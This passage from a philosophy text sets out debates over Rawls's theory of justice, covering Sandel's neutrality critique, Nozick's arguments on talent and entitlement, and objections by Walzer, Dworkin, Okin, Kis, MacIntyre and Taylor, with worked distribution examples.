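Some liberals defend legal abortion by saying that the state should take no side on when human life begins and should leave the decision to each woman. Sandel supports a right to abortion but denies that this defence is neutral. If the Catholic Church is right about the moral status of the fetus, he says, the law permits about 1.5 million deaths a year, and liberals would have to show that toleration and women's equality outweigh those deaths. He would rather argue openly that an early fetus differs morally from a child. In his 1997 lecture, Sandel adds that the Supreme Court damaged its own legitimacy in *Roe v. Wade* by pretending to be neutral.

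Nagel objects that this begs the question, because people who first establish that the Catholic view is false have answered the moral question and can no longer claim to set it aside. He is right about what setting a question aside means, but Sandel doubts that doing so is justified here. Nagel's own test is that the state should be neutral about what it can leave to private choice, and whether abortion is a private choice depends partly on whether it kills another person. A liberal could avoid this problem by showing that a woman may end a pregnancy even if the fetus is a person, but Sandel notes that Rawls does not explain why that would be so. Sandel's objection therefore holds for abortion, although it does not favour either side of the moral dispute.

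### Disagreement about justice

Rawls keeps ideas of the good out of basic law because reasonable people disagree about them. Sandel answers that people also disagree about justice, in disputes over affirmative action, taxation, health care, immigration and capital punishment, among others. If reasonable disagreement were enough to exclude a religious view, it would also exclude every contested view of justice, leaving very little basis for law.

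Rawls could reply that these disputes are about how to apply principles that everyone accepts. This is plausible for free speech, where people who support the same right argue over whether it covers racial abuse or campaign donations. The reply is not plausible for the difference principle, because libertarians such as Nozick and the economist Milton Friedman reject the principle itself. They deny that the state should redistribute income to help the least advantaged, so their disagreement is not only about which policies would work.

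Sandel concludes that Rawls must regard libertarians' disagreement with him as unreasonable, though he grants that Rawls never says so. Sandel doesn't find this position absurd, because he thinks Rawls has good arguments against libertarians. But if argument can show that one contested view of justice is better than another, it might do the same for views of the good. Sandel's example is the moral worth of gay relationships. Critics say that sex should serve procreation. Defenders reply that sex between infertile partners doesn't serve it either, and that love and responsibility can also give sex its worth. Sandel thinks people can test these claims against their other convictions, just as Rawls tests principles of justice.

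Nagel answers that liberals have always known how deep disagreements about justice go, and claim only that the state does not have to settle every disagreement about the good life. A country has to decide on taxes together, since leaving all market incomes alone is also a decision, but it does not have to decide which religion people will practise.

This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of disagreement differently, but it does not always keep judgments about the good out of politics. Nagel himself thinks that the case for gay marriage, unlike the case against sodomy laws, requires the state to judge the worth of gay relationships, because marriage is a public institution. Rosen, also a liberal, suspects that people agree more readily about virtues such as honesty and kindness than about political principles. Sandel is therefore right that disagreement alone cannot explain why Rawls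 excludes only ideas of the good from politics. Liberals also need a moral premise, such as Rawls's view that citizens who exercise power over each other owe each other reasons that all might accept. People can accept this premise without doubting their own religion.

### The difference principle as one view among several

In his later work, Rawls claims much less for the difference principle than for the basic liberties. A note in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* separates constitutional essentials, such as the political rights and liberties that a written constitution may include, from questions of basic economic and social justice that a constitution does not cover. He can think of no justification for denying some people religious freedom, or women the vote, that those people could reasonably accept.

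Rawls allows for a family of reasonable liberal views on economic justice. Each must specify basic rights, liberties and opportunities, give them special priority, and ensure that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms, but it need not require making the worst off as well off as possible. In a 1998 letter to his publisher, Rawls wrote that his own theory now had only "a minor role" as one such view among others.

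Suppose an income of $18,000 is enough for people to make effective use of their liberties. One policy would give the least advantaged group $24,000 and produce an average income of $40,000. Another would give that group $20,000 and produce an average of $55,000. The difference principle favours the first policy. Someone who wants the highest average once everyone has enough will favour the second, and Rawls can consider this person mistaken but still reasonable. If a majority enacts the second policy after everyone has argued and voted by the standards of public reason, he regards it as legitimate law, binding even on those who preferred the first.

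Rawls therefore does not have to call everyone who rejects the difference principle unreasonable, as Sandel supposed he did. But he still excludes libertarians who think that the state may never tax some people to provide for others, because they reject the guarantee of adequate means. Nagel's point about collective decisions shows that a country must have some rules about property and tax, but not that the libertarians' rules are wrong. To show that, Rawls has to return to arguments from *A Theory of Justice*, including his claim that the distribution of natural talents is morally arbitrary.

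## Who may claim the benefits of talent

Rawls's case against the libertarians starts from the claim that nobody deserves to have been born stronger or cleverer than others, or into a richer family. He treats this as a fixed point of our moral judgments. He extends it to effort, because the character that makes someone work hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing for which that person can claim no credit. Under what he calls the system of natural liberty, a free market with careers legally open to all, these accidents help determine people's incomes, which Rawls considers the system's most obvious injustice.

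Rawls does not conclude that society should even out people's talents. He holds that their natural distribution is a fact, neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what institutions do with it. He describes the difference principle as "an agreement to regard the distribution of natural talents as a common asset". Under this principle, gifted people may benefit from their gifts only on terms that also help the less gifted. Kernohan (1990), in *Rawls and the Collective Ownership of Natural Abilities*, reads Rawls as suggesting that people's talents are common property.

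Nozick and Sandel both attack this step. Nozick wants to show that the state may not redistribute what talented people earn. Sandel does not object to sharing, but thinks it requires a kind of community that Rawls's theory leaves no room for.

### From luck to sharing

Suppose that nobody deserves their talents. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, looks for an argument that leads from there to the conclusion that talents should not affect what people hold. He begins with this one:

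1. People should have only what they morally deserve.
2. Nobody morally deserves their natural talents.
3. If something undeserved helps to determine a person's holdings, the holdings are undeserved too.
4. So natural talents should not help to determine people's holdings.

Rawls cannot use this argument, because he rejects the first premise. He denies that society should distribute income by moral desert, and his own principle allows higher pay for people with rare talents when incentives are needed. He also cannot say that luck makes every distribution it influences morally suspect, since luck also influences who receives those incentives.

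Nozick finds more promise in the argument that holdings should be equal unless there is a moral reason for inequality, and that undeserved talent is no such reason. But he asks why equality should be the default. Someone who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door does not have to justify treating the two owners differently. Nozick accepts that governments must justify unequal treatment, but argues that most income in a free society comes from many separate choices by people spending their own money. Rawls can agree about the cinema, since his principles apply only to the basic structure, which a government does impose on everyone. He still needs a reason to start from equality, and the fact that talent is a matter of luck is not such a reason.

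Nozick's own view depends on the difference between deserving something and being entitled to it. A child whose grandparents give her a bicycle has a right to it, although she did nothing to earn it. Even when people do earn something, such as praise for a painting, they need not have earned the eyesight and talent they used. The grounds of desert, Nozick says, need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". He offers a counterargument that does not mention desert:

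1. People are entitled to their natural talents.
2. If they are entitled to something, they are entitled to whatever flows from it by legitimate processes.
3. Their holdings flow from their talents.
4. So they are entitled to their holdings.

The first premise is hard to deny, since nobody else has a right to a painter's eyes. The argument depends much more on the second. A footballer's salary flows from the player's talent, but also from stadiums, broadcasting contracts and the courts that enforce them. A right to one's own legs does not obviously include a right to the full, untaxed market price of using them. Nozick would answer that the spectators were entitled to the money they paid. That answer requires a theory of how people become entitled to things, so the argument cannot replace such a theory.

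Nozick also finds an ambiguity in Rawls's phrase "arbitrary from a moral point of view". It can mean that there is no moral reason why a person should have some feature, or that having the feature has no moral consequences. The ability to reason is arbitrary in the first sense, because it depends on which genes a person happens to inherit, but it has important moral consequences. If the parties in the original position could know nothing about themselves that came from luck, they could not even know that they were rational. Rawls has a better reason to hide their talents from them, which is to prevent bias, the veil's usual purpose. That reason would hold even if everyone deserved their talents.

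### Terms for two people

Rawls also argues that because nobody could live a satisfactory life without cooperation, its benefits should be divided so that everyone, including those who are less well placed, is willing to take part. Nozick replies that this argument applies equally to the better endowed, who could ask why Rawls's terms are fair to them.

Suppose that A makes 10 working alone and B makes 4, and that together they make 20. Cooperation adds 6 to the 14 they would make separately. Nozick complains that Rawls writes as if the whole product were up for division, without separating this from the question of how to divide the gain. Here are three possible divisions:

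| Rule | A gets | B gets | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the gain | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal split of the product | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximin, if A will cooperate only for at least 11 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

If A and B split the gain equally, B can complain that A still has 6 more because of gifts that neither of them deserved. If they split the whole product equally, A can complain that B takes the entire gain, leaving A no better off than without cooperating.

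Maximin would favour 10 each if A were willing to work for 10. Since A holds out for 11, B, who is worse off, can get at most 9. A can complain that B receives five of the six extra units, and B can ask why A needs 11. If the extra unit pays for A's training, B has little to object to, but if A simply refuses to work for less, B gets one unit less because of A's obstinacy. The result depends heavily on what A demands. If A held out for 13, maximin would give 13 and 7, the same as an equal split of the gain.

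Nozick imagines the worse endowed (B) offering to cooperate only if they get as much as possible. He then imagines the better endowed (A) demanding the same for themselves, so that if B would cooperate for 5, A would take 15. Nozick thinks this second proposal is outrageous and asks why the first is any better. Rawls can reply that his principle favours whoever ends up with less, while the reversed principle favours whoever already has more. But this difference matters only if justice depends on how much people end up with rather than on how much they gain by cooperating, which is what A and B disagree about.

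Rawls also says it is unjust that "some should have less in order that others may prosper". Nozick doubts that this can support the difference principle. His life might improve if you became his slave, but your refusal does not cause his present condition. We would call it the cause only if we already thought you owed him your service. Likewise, if A gets 13 and B gets 7, B can say that he has less so that A may prosper only if he already had a claim to more than 7. If A gets 11 and B gets 9, A can make the same complaint only by assuming a prior claim to more than 11.

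Nozick argues that Rawls cannot call the contributions of A and B inseparable and conclude that they have equal claims to everything, because Rawls's principle requires us to know whose work calls for incentives and whether those incentives pay for themselves. The principle does require this, but we can know what difference a person makes without knowing how much of the product that person made. The product would fall from 20 to 4 if A left, and from 20 to 10 if B left. These losses of 16 and 10 add up to 26, more than the whole product, so A and B cannot both be paid the difference they make. Nozick also distinguishes the difference someone makes from what that person produces, and bases entitlement on neither.

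Nozick thinks that A should compare cooperating with B to cooperating with other talented people, rather than to working alone. Suppose two talented people could make 26 together, two less talented people could make 10, and all four could make 40. The talented pair could have 13 each without the others, so they would turn down 11 each. Nozick suspects that the less talented gain more from general cooperation, because they benefit from other people's inventions and new methods of production, but he gives no measurements. He does not infer that the talented should get more than they would in a free market, or that 13 for A and 7 for B is the fair division. On his view, any division that A and B freely accept is just, and in the two-person case A's share could fall anywhere between 10 and 16.

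### Sandel's missing "we"

Rawls faults utilitarians for treating many separate people as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick starts from very nearly the same complaint. But while Rawls looks for principles that separate people would all agree to, Nozick concludes that nobody may impose sacrifices on one person for the sake of others, even to make the distribution fairer. He therefore thinks that Rawls repeats the utilitarians' mistake by treating one person's talents as a resource for others.

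Rawls could answer that his principle uses a person's talents without using the person. Nozick doubts that any coherent idea of a person remains if people are distinguished so sharply from their abilities. He also wonders why people "thick with particular traits" should be glad that only a purified self within them escapes being used.

This is close to Sandel's complaint about the unencumbered self, and he builds on it. His chapter *Possession, Desert, and Distributive Justice* describes Nozick's theory as a rival to Rawls's that is "in some ways strikingly similar". He gives a short version of his own argument in *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self*. If a person's good looks are only something they happen to have, and no part of who they are, then perhaps they do not deserve the benefits those looks bring. But it does not follow that society deserves them. A talent belongs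 to a particular society as much by accident as to a particular person, so if luck defeats the person's claim to the benefits, it seems to defeat the society's claim as well.

Sandel concludes that the difference principle needs a prior moral tie between the people who share. Without one, applying the principle means using some people for other people's ends, which is what Rawls accuses utilitarians of doing. A reviewer of Sandel's book in Partisan Review (1984) explains Sandel's alternative, a "wider subject of possession", as a community that owns the talents its members carry, so that we think of the moral subject "as a 'we' rather than an 'I'". If a family saves for years to put one daughter through medical school and she later helps to pay for her brother's education, she may not feel used, because she regards her career as partly the family's achievement. Sandel thinks Rawls needs something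 like this for a whole society but cannot have it, because Rawls's account of persons excludes constitutive attachments.

Sandel probably cannot rely on such a community either. Many people identify this closely with a family or a church, but few do with everyone who pays tax to the same treasury. Sandel says that the nation proved too large for the shared self-understanding that such a community needs, except at extraordinary moments such as war. If sharing required this identification, the poor would have a claim only where the rich already identified with them. A community that owned its members' talents would also threaten their freedom far more than the difference principle does.

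### What is held in common

Rawls later explained that the common asset is the distribution of talents, meaning the differences between people, and not the talents themselves. He compares society to an orchestra whose members could each have learned any instrument equally well. Each masters one, and together they achieve what none could achieve alone. Rawls says that if anyone owns a person's abilities, it is that person, and that the basic liberties already protect everyone's body and mind.

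Rawls has an answer to the charge that his theory makes people the property of society. Nozick asked why, if talents are a public asset, the state should not tax people on what they could earn, since anyone who leaves a gift unused is wasting public property. Rawls can reply that such a tax would interfere with free choice of occupation, because a gifted lawyer who preferred to teach might have to practise law to pay it. But a constraint remains. A need not work with B, but if they do work together, the law will limit the terms they can agree on. Nozick, who elsewhere compares taxes on earnings to forced labour, likens this to a horse in harness, which may never have to move but must pull the wagon if it does.

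The orchestra example also does not show that the difference principle is the right way to share. If only the benefits of people's differences are common, A and B have 6 of the 20 to share, and they could take 3 each. To defend a split of 11 and 9, Rawls has to deny that A has a prior claim to the first 10.

Rawls has grounds for denying it. *The Basic Structure as Subject* argues that a society's main institutions assign fundamental rights and shape how people share its advantages. Outside the example, a person who makes 10 "alone" uses skills that others taught, tools that others made, and land that the law keeps others from taking. National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* remarks that political life did not begin with people sitting in the state of nature with their brokerage accounts. As with Locke's propertied contractors, A can drive a hard bargain because A could do well without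 B, but that does not make the bargain fair.

The same article calls property rights "artifacts of law", but this doesn't settle the matter, because laws can violate people's rights. Rawls agrees that slavery was unjust even where it was legal. So people have some moral claims that institutions must respect, and Nozick thinks these include a claim to what they produce. He imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who work alone on separate islands for two years and then learn by radio that some have much more than others. The poorest might ask for a share, but Nozick thinks justice doesn't require the others to send one, because it is clear who is entitled to what. Anyone who agrees accepts that people can own what they make without a society to assign it to them. Rawls can still deny that we can conclude much from this about people whose skills and opportunities depend on one another, as everyone's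 do in a modern economy.

Rawls replaces prior desert with legitimate expectations. When fair public rules promise a reward for doing something, those who do it are entitled to the reward. If the rules give A 11, a government that later took back 2 would wrong A. Rawls adds that a fair system rewards people for training their talents and using them to benefit others as well as themselves, rather than for having them. So Sandel goes too far when he says that, on Rawls's view, nobody can deserve anything. But as Rawls acknowledges, we cannot use legitimate expectations to choose the rules, because a rule that gave A 13 would create expectations too. Neither Rawls nor Nozick bases distribution on moral desert, and MacIntyre criticizes both for this, but they disagree about whether people can be entitled to their earnings before there are any rules.

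Rawls's replies largely answer Sandel. The difference principle does need a "we", but this group does not have to own anyone's talents or make its members who they are. Citizens impose laws on one another, and most were born under those laws. That tie is neither chosen nor constitutive, but it is enough to let B ask A to justify rules that leave B with 7. Its weakness is that it covers only people who share the same institutions. An equally poor person across the border has no claim under the difference principle, even though where people are born is as much a matter of luck as their talent.

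Nozick's objection is stronger, because it shows that luck alone cannot justify the difference principle. The role of luck only refutes the claim that the talented deserve more whatever the rules are. Rawls himself wrote in 1971 that his remarks about luck were not strictly an argument for the principle, and that such an argument has to be made from the original position. In this example, that argument does not require people to be extremely cautious. All three divisions add up to 20, so someone with an equal chance of being A or B can expect an average of 10 under any of them. A will not accept 10, which rules out an equal split, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would then choose 11 and 9 over 13 and 7.

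A can still object that the veil hides who would have made 10 and who would have made 4, which is the one fact that supports A's claim. If people have rights to what they produce before any society makes rules about it, the veil excludes something that a theory of justice must take into account. Nozick has not yet shown that people have such rights, because his premise that they are entitled to whatever flows from their talents assumes it.

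## Goods whose meaning depends on a community

Nozick complains that the veil hides who produced what. The American political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), thinks it also hides what goods mean to the people who provide and use them. On his view, nobody can say how to share medical care or public office without knowing these meanings, which differ between societies. This objection does not rely on Sandel's criticism of the unencumbered self. Neither do Alasdair MacIntyre's objection about desert and Charles Taylor's about the social conditions of freedom, both of which apply to Nozick as well as Rawls.

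### When one good buys all the others

Walzer holds that people create goods together, and that what a good means to them determines who should get it. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, repeats Walzer's example of bread, which can be a basic food, the body of Christ or a way to welcome a guest. Walzer calls the area in which one principle of distribution applies a sphere. As he interprets shared meanings in the United States, medical care should go to the sick, punishment to those who deserve it, and yachts to whoever can pay for them.

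Egalitarians usually object that a few people hold most of some good, such as money. Walzer worries more about dominance, where holding one good brings a person all the others. Equal incomes would not last, because people would soon make different decisions with their money. He would rather let incomes differ and stop money from buying what should not be for sale. His rule is that people should not get one good just because they hold another, unless the meaning of the good they receive allows it. Anyone with the money may buy a yacht, for example. He calls the result complex equality. The winner and loser of an election are unequal in politics, but not in general, so long as the office does not also bring the winner better doctors or schools. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer’s Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, therefore interprets complex equality as equal freedom from domination.

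Walzer's rule allows the same people to win in every sphere if they win by each sphere's own standards. Clever and energetic people might earn the most, win the elections and fill the best universities. Walzer makes what he calls a "democratic wager" that talents are too varied for this, since people with good memories may lack endurance, compassion or mechanical skill. He admits that advantages convert into one another in subtle ways. If he is wrong, a society could follow his rule exactly and still have an upper class. Rawls's difference principle would at least require that class's advantages to benefit the people at the bottom.

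### Medical care, office and money

Walzer bases his argument about medical care on the value that modern people place on a long life without pain. He thinks earlier societies cared less about longevity, partly because more people believed in an afterlife. Americans also already pay for hospitals and medical research out of common funds. He concludes that the United States should provide care to all citizens according to need. But he does not think every rich society must do so, because another society might have reason to spend its wealth on curing souls instead.

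Modern citizens connect public office with careers and qualifications, so a minister's love for her brother is a good reason to invite him to dinner but not to make him a judge. Money is the right way to distribute commodities, but people who have it often try to use it to gain other goods. George Pullman, who manufactured railway carriages, built a town around his factory and tried to control his workers' lives there as he controlled his machines. Walzer saw this as an attempt to turn success in the market into political power.

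Rawls's parties cannot reason in this way because they do not know the history of their own society, so they cannot tell whether its members regard medicine as a need or a luxury. Walzer doubts that the parties could take even the meaning of bread for granted. If a people's gods demanded that they burn their bread, it would not be clear that bread was primarily for eating.

Rawls can answer that he lifts the veil in stages. After the parties have chosen the principles, delegates write a constitution and legislators make laws, and at each stage they know more about their society. Legislators could learn that citizens regard medical care as a need. But they would still have to apply principles that the parties chose without this knowledge, which can lead to a conflict with Walzer.

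Suppose a public hospital performs 100 operations a month and treats the most urgent cases first. It then sells five places a month at the front of the queue, and the fees pay for ten extra operations. That leaves 105 operations for everyone else, so the other patients wait no longer than before and some get treatment sooner. A planner who ranks arrangements by how the worst-off patients fare would approve. Walzer's rule forbids the sale because money decides who goes first. But forbidding it would leave five other patients a month without an operation, and the meaning of medical care seems a weak reason to give them. Walzer could add that a hospital that relies on fees may come to serve the people who pay them. That is a stronger reason, but it is about consequences, and a follower of Rawls can accept it too.

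### Who decides what a good means

In an April 1983 review of Walzer's book for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that Americans share the meanings Walzer's theory depends on. Americans pay for some care for the old and the poor, but let richer people buy much better care. They also disagree about which sphere a good belongs to. For example, wealth influences American elections mainly by buying television time. Some think this amounts to buying office, while others think limits on it violate free speech and property rights. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) likewise objects that Walzer underestimates social diversity and offers no clear method for resolving conflicts.

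Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that July. He argued that people can disagree within a tradition and still share its meanings. For instance, both sides of the usual argument about racial quotas accept that office has some connection with talent and performance. Where people come from radically different traditions, politics may have to replace justice for a time and provide a neutral framework while a common life develops. For disagreements within a tradition, he borrowed Dworkin's own account of how judges should decide hard cases. Dworkin imagines an ideal judge, Hercules, who looks for the principles that underlie a legal system's past decisions. Walzer thinks social critics can study a society's practices in the same way.

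Dworkin answered that this method cannot do what Walzer wants. The American record on medical care fits at least three interpretations:

- Medical care belongs to the market, and the public programmes are mistakes.
- It belongs to the sphere of need, and the privileges of the rich are mistakes.
- Justice requires just the mixture that Americans have.

When several interpretations fit many of the past decisions, Hercules picks the one that comes closest to what justice requires in the abstract. To do the same, a social critic would need an idea of justice that did not come from the society's own practices, which Walzer rejects. Without it, he has no evident way to choose among the three. Anyone who wants to build local values into an AI system faces the same difficulty. Walzer's method can still rule out some interpretations, such as the implausible claim that Americans regard surgery as a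 prize for good citizenship, but it does not show that Americans owe each other a national health service.

Walzer says that a society is just if it lives by its members' shared understandings, so, as Dworkin points out, a caste society is just if its traditions accept caste, and dividing goods equally there would be unjust. Walzer does not deny this, but he insists in *Spheres of Justice* that the acceptance must be genuine. If the lower castes are angry, the society does not share one understanding, and justice has to take account of theirs. He also allows a visitor to try to persuade villagers that the doctrines behind caste are false. But on his theory, the visitor cannot say that the system was already unjust while everyone believed in it. Dworkin thinks that justice is "our critic not our mirror", and that Walzer's theory misses this central feature of how people argue about it.

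In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argues that the meanings a society appears to share may be those of its dominant members. If one group has long controlled the schools, the temples and the law, other people may have no way to express a rival view, or may never have heard one. The wife in an earlier example who never complains about giving up her career may have learned as a girl that careers are for men. Her acceptance is then partly a product of the arrangement it supposedly justifies. Okin does see some use in Walzer's rule against dominance, since a husband's higher pay should not give him the final say at home. But if a community believes that higher pay should give him the final say, feminists who apply the rule there are no longer following that community's understandings.

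Walzer replies that critics rarely need principles from outside their own community. When they complain that the rich buy offices, or that the poor are punished instead of the guilty, their audience already believes this is wrong. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he adds that rulers have to justify their power by claiming to serve everyone, so their subjects can hold them to that claim. The 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls did something similar when it rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that all men and women are created equal.

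This answer works well where the rulers profess equality, but less well where they do not. Where people believe that someone is born into the lowest caste because of what they did in a past life, a critic can appeal to that doctrine to demand that priests perform their duties, but will find little support in it for abolishing the priests' privileges. Traditions can also be inconsistent, as the American tradition was on slavery, and a critic then needs a reason to prefer one part to another.

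### A list that suits every way of life

Rawls could avoid these difficulties if everyone had reason to want his primary goods, whatever they valued. The Hungarian philosopher János Kis denies that they do. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the veil requires a neutral list of primary goods but cannot provide one:

1. The parties do not know their own aims, so they need something else to maximise.
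2. Rawls gives them primary goods, and says that more is always better than less.
3. This is true only if nobody has an aim that conflicts with having more of these goods and outweighs it.
4. Some people do have such aims.
5. So the parties cannot tell when having more primary goods would be to their advantage.

To support the fourth premise, Kis compares two societies that both protect basic rights. One has private property, markets, and associations that people can join or leave at will. In the other, relatives and neighbours have overlapping claims to the same resources, have open-ended duties to help each other, and are born into lasting communities. The market society will probably have higher incomes. It also ranks higher on Rawls's list because he thinks people's self-respect rests on equal rights and freely formed associations. A communalist, who prefers the other society, thinks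 self-respect should rest on belonging and tradition. They disagree about what makes self-respect appropriate, so measuring which society's members feel better about themselves would not settle the matter.

Kis considers three defences of the list. Allen Buchanan argues that since anyone's view of the good life may be mistaken, it is rational to want the means to change it, such as free speech and wealth. Kis replies that people can admit they may be wrong without giving every rival view an equal chance. He imagines an ascetic who gives away everything he does not need to survive. If this man starts saving in case he later becomes a hedonist, he is already failing to live as he thinks he should.

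Kymlicka responds that communalists who cannot persuade enough people to join them have no complaint, since others are free to choose differently. Kis answers that a communal economy can collapse without anyone choosing to end it. Suppose families share food after bad harvests. One year, a family with a surplus sells some of it, expecting its neighbours to keep sharing. If many families do the same, those with poor harvests have to borrow in the market. They have no surplus later to help others, so the sharing ends even though every family wanted it to continue.

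The remaining defence is to ask which misfit would be worse off, a communalist in the market society or an individualist in the communal one. If their incomes are equal, the answer depends on how much each society damages its misfit's self-respect. But that depends on which of them is right about self-respect, so the comparison cannot be neutral either.

Kis concludes that Rawls faces a dilemma. The parties have no rational basis for a choice behind the veil, but without it they know their aims and circumstances and will bargain from unequal positions. It would not help to replace the list with a single resource that people could turn into anything they liked, which the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman calls manna. Parties who wanted only as much manna as possible would have no reason to put free speech before wealth.

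Rawls has a reply to the example of the ascetic. He points out in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want, so the parties lose nothing by securing a large share. The ascetic can give his income away, but the communalist cannot exchange a market economy for a network of mutual obligations. So Kis is right that the list favours some ways of life. The list would still give the parties some guidance because it suits most lives, but they could no longer claim to be impartial between all of them.

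In his later work, Rawls accepts much of this and presents primary goods as what citizens of a constitutional democracy need. Kis thinks this concedes too much, because a theory addressed only to such citizens cannot show that constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. Rawls could still defend the ideal of free and equal citizens on moral grounds, but he would then have to argue with communalists directly.

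### Desert among strangers

In the chapter of *After Virtue* (1981) on justice as a virtue, MacIntyre describes two people arguing about tax. One has saved from modest earnings to buy a house and educate his children, and resents taxes that threaten his plans. The other is troubled by how arbitrary inequalities are and wants to tax people like the first to help the poor. MacIntyre thinks Nozick's theory gives the first person a principle to support his position, and Rawls's theory does the same for the second. He treats their quarrel as a sign of disorder in modern morality. Chow explains in *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* that, for MacIntyre, such disputes start from premises with no common basis for making progress.

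But MacIntyre also groups Rawls's case for redistribution with Nozick's defence of private property on matters that he considers vital, as Peter Sedgwick observes in a review. The saver in MacIntyre's example would say that he deserves what he worked for, and his opponent would say that the poor do not deserve to be poor. Neither Rawls nor Nozick can use these claims about desert as they stand. MacIntyre explains this by saying that both philosophers picture society as strangers who have landed on a desert island and need rules to protect themselves from one another. In his view, people can deserve different shares only if they contribute to a common purpose.

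A lifeboat crew can usually say which member deserves a medal because they agree on the boat's purpose. Citizens do not agree on their country's purpose, so it is much harder to say whether a nurse deserves more of the national income than a banker. MacIntyre accepts that modern nations lack a common purpose and considers this a fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he wants to transform essentially the entire modern world. He therefore identifies something that Rawls and Nozick leave out, but provides no rule for dividing income in existing societies. Okin adds that the older traditions he admires often excluded women from the purposes used to judge desert.

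Walzer gives desert a smaller role, mainly in honours and punishments. He says Rawls deserved the honours he won for *A Theory of Justice*, even if Rawls owed his intelligence to luck. Rawls need not object, because his principles cover the basic structure and leave academies free to award prizes for merit. The saver's complaint is harder for Rawls to answer. He can say the saver is entitled to what fair rules promised him, but the saver believes his work would have deserved a reward even if the rules had promised nothing.

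### The society behind the rights

Charles Taylor's essay "Atomism" (1979) is aimed at theories such as Nozick's, which give individuals rights but no duty to belong to a society or support it unless they have agreed to. *Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* (2010) summarises his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People have rights to important liberties because the capacity to choose how to live is valuable.
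2. Anyone who values this capacity should want to develop it, in other people as well as themselves.
3. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society.
4. So anyone who claims these rights has an obligation to support a society of that kind.

The third premise is very plausible. A child who grew up without language, schools or any contact with other ways of life could hardly choose between careers or religions. The first premise fits the view of Nozick, who suggests that people have rights because they can shape their lives according to an overall plan. If he also grants the second, he cannot say that people who never agreed to support their society owe it nothing.

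Taylor's argument also raises a question for Rawls. The parties in his original position already have the capacity to form and revise their aims, and they ask only how to divide the goods that serve it. But a culture in which people learn to think for themselves cannot be divided into shares. Rawls denies that the state may subsidise universities or theatres merely because they are valuable in themselves, though he allows subsidies that help secure equal liberties or benefit the least advantaged. He also holds that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. He can therefore accept most of Taylor's conclusion, whereas Nozick can accept much less of it.

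Nozick would probably reject the second premise, or deny that it creates a duty that the state may enforce. We can value eyesight without owing strangers the cost of an eye operation. He also argues that people do not incur debts merely by receiving benefits. If your neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the street, you need not give up a day to run it, even if you enjoyed listening. But Taylor's argument rests on consistency rather than gratitude for benefits. He thinks it inconsistent to demand respect for your own freedom because choice is valuable, and then not to care whether anyone else becomes able to choose. That supports a moral duty, but Taylor needs a further argument to show that the state may enforce it through taxation.

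In "The Nature and Scope of Distributive Justice" (1985), Taylor argues that fair shares depend on what people have come together to do. Among partners who work together to become richer, those who contribute more can reasonably ask for more. Citizens who jointly maintain a free way of life depend on one another for something that none could have alone, which favours more equal shares. Modern democracies are both kinds of association, so Taylor doubts that one principle can cover them. This counts against Rawls's difference principle, and equally against a theory that looks only at how individuals acquired what they own. But Taylor's argument does not settle how much anyone owes, and Nozick could concede a small duty to help maintain schools and courts while denying that society has any claim to the rest of a person's holdings.

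## Nozick's entitlement theory and the exclusion of history

Nozick dislikes the term "distributive justice" because it suggests that somebody hands out a stock of goods and could correct the shares afterwards, like a parent who has cut a pie badly. In a free society, he says, nobody distributes income, just as nobody distributes spouses where people choose whom to marry. He therefore speaks of people's "holdings" and asks how people become entitled to them. His case against Rawls depends heavily on the answer, which has to show that people can have a claim to what they make or buy even if no society granted it.

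### Acquisition, transfer and rectification

The entitlement theory has three principles. Just acquisition concerns how people come to own previously unowned things. Just transfer concerns how holdings pass from one person to another, for instance by sale or gift but not by theft or fraud. Rectification concerns what people must do when someone has violated either of the first two principles.

For a world without such violations, Nozick gives an inductive definition, which settles the first case and then supplies a rule for moving from each case to the next:

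1. Anyone who acquires a holding as the principle of just acquisition requires is entitled to it.
2. Anyone who gets a holding as the principle of just transfer requires, from someone entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. Nobody is entitled to a holding except through rules 1 and 2, applied as often as necessary.

In Nozick's theory, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Suppose a potter digs clay from unowned ground and sells a pot to a neighbour, who gives it to a niece. The niece is entitled to the pot because the potter acquired the clay justly and the sale and the gift were both just transfers. If the neighbour had stolen the pot, the niece would not be entitled to it, even if she knew nothing about the theft.

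Nozick compares just transfers to rules of inference in logic. Just transfers lead from just holdings only to just holdings, as valid rules lead from true premises only to true conclusions. But a conclusion is true if it could be deduced from true premises, even if nobody ever deduces it, and here the comparison fails, because the fact that a holding could have come about justly does not make it just. A thief's victims could have given him their money, but they did not, so he has no right to it. Rawls likewise argues that a distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it.

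Vallentyne (2011) points out in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* that the three principles do not mention the rights people start with, such as rights over their own bodies. People do not acquire their bodies by finding or buying them, so Vallentyne adds a principle of initial rights, which Nozick clearly takes for granted.

Nozick also leaves the content of all three principles unstated, which is a more serious gap. He calls the principles of acquisition and transfer complicated truths that he will not formulate, and he merely supposes that further work will produce a principle of rectification. Without this content, the form of the theory excludes very little. Nozick notes that someone could write a "principle of transfer" that requires people with more than the average income to give the excess to people with less. He replies that no correct principle would be like this, but he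 can't show that without the principle's content.

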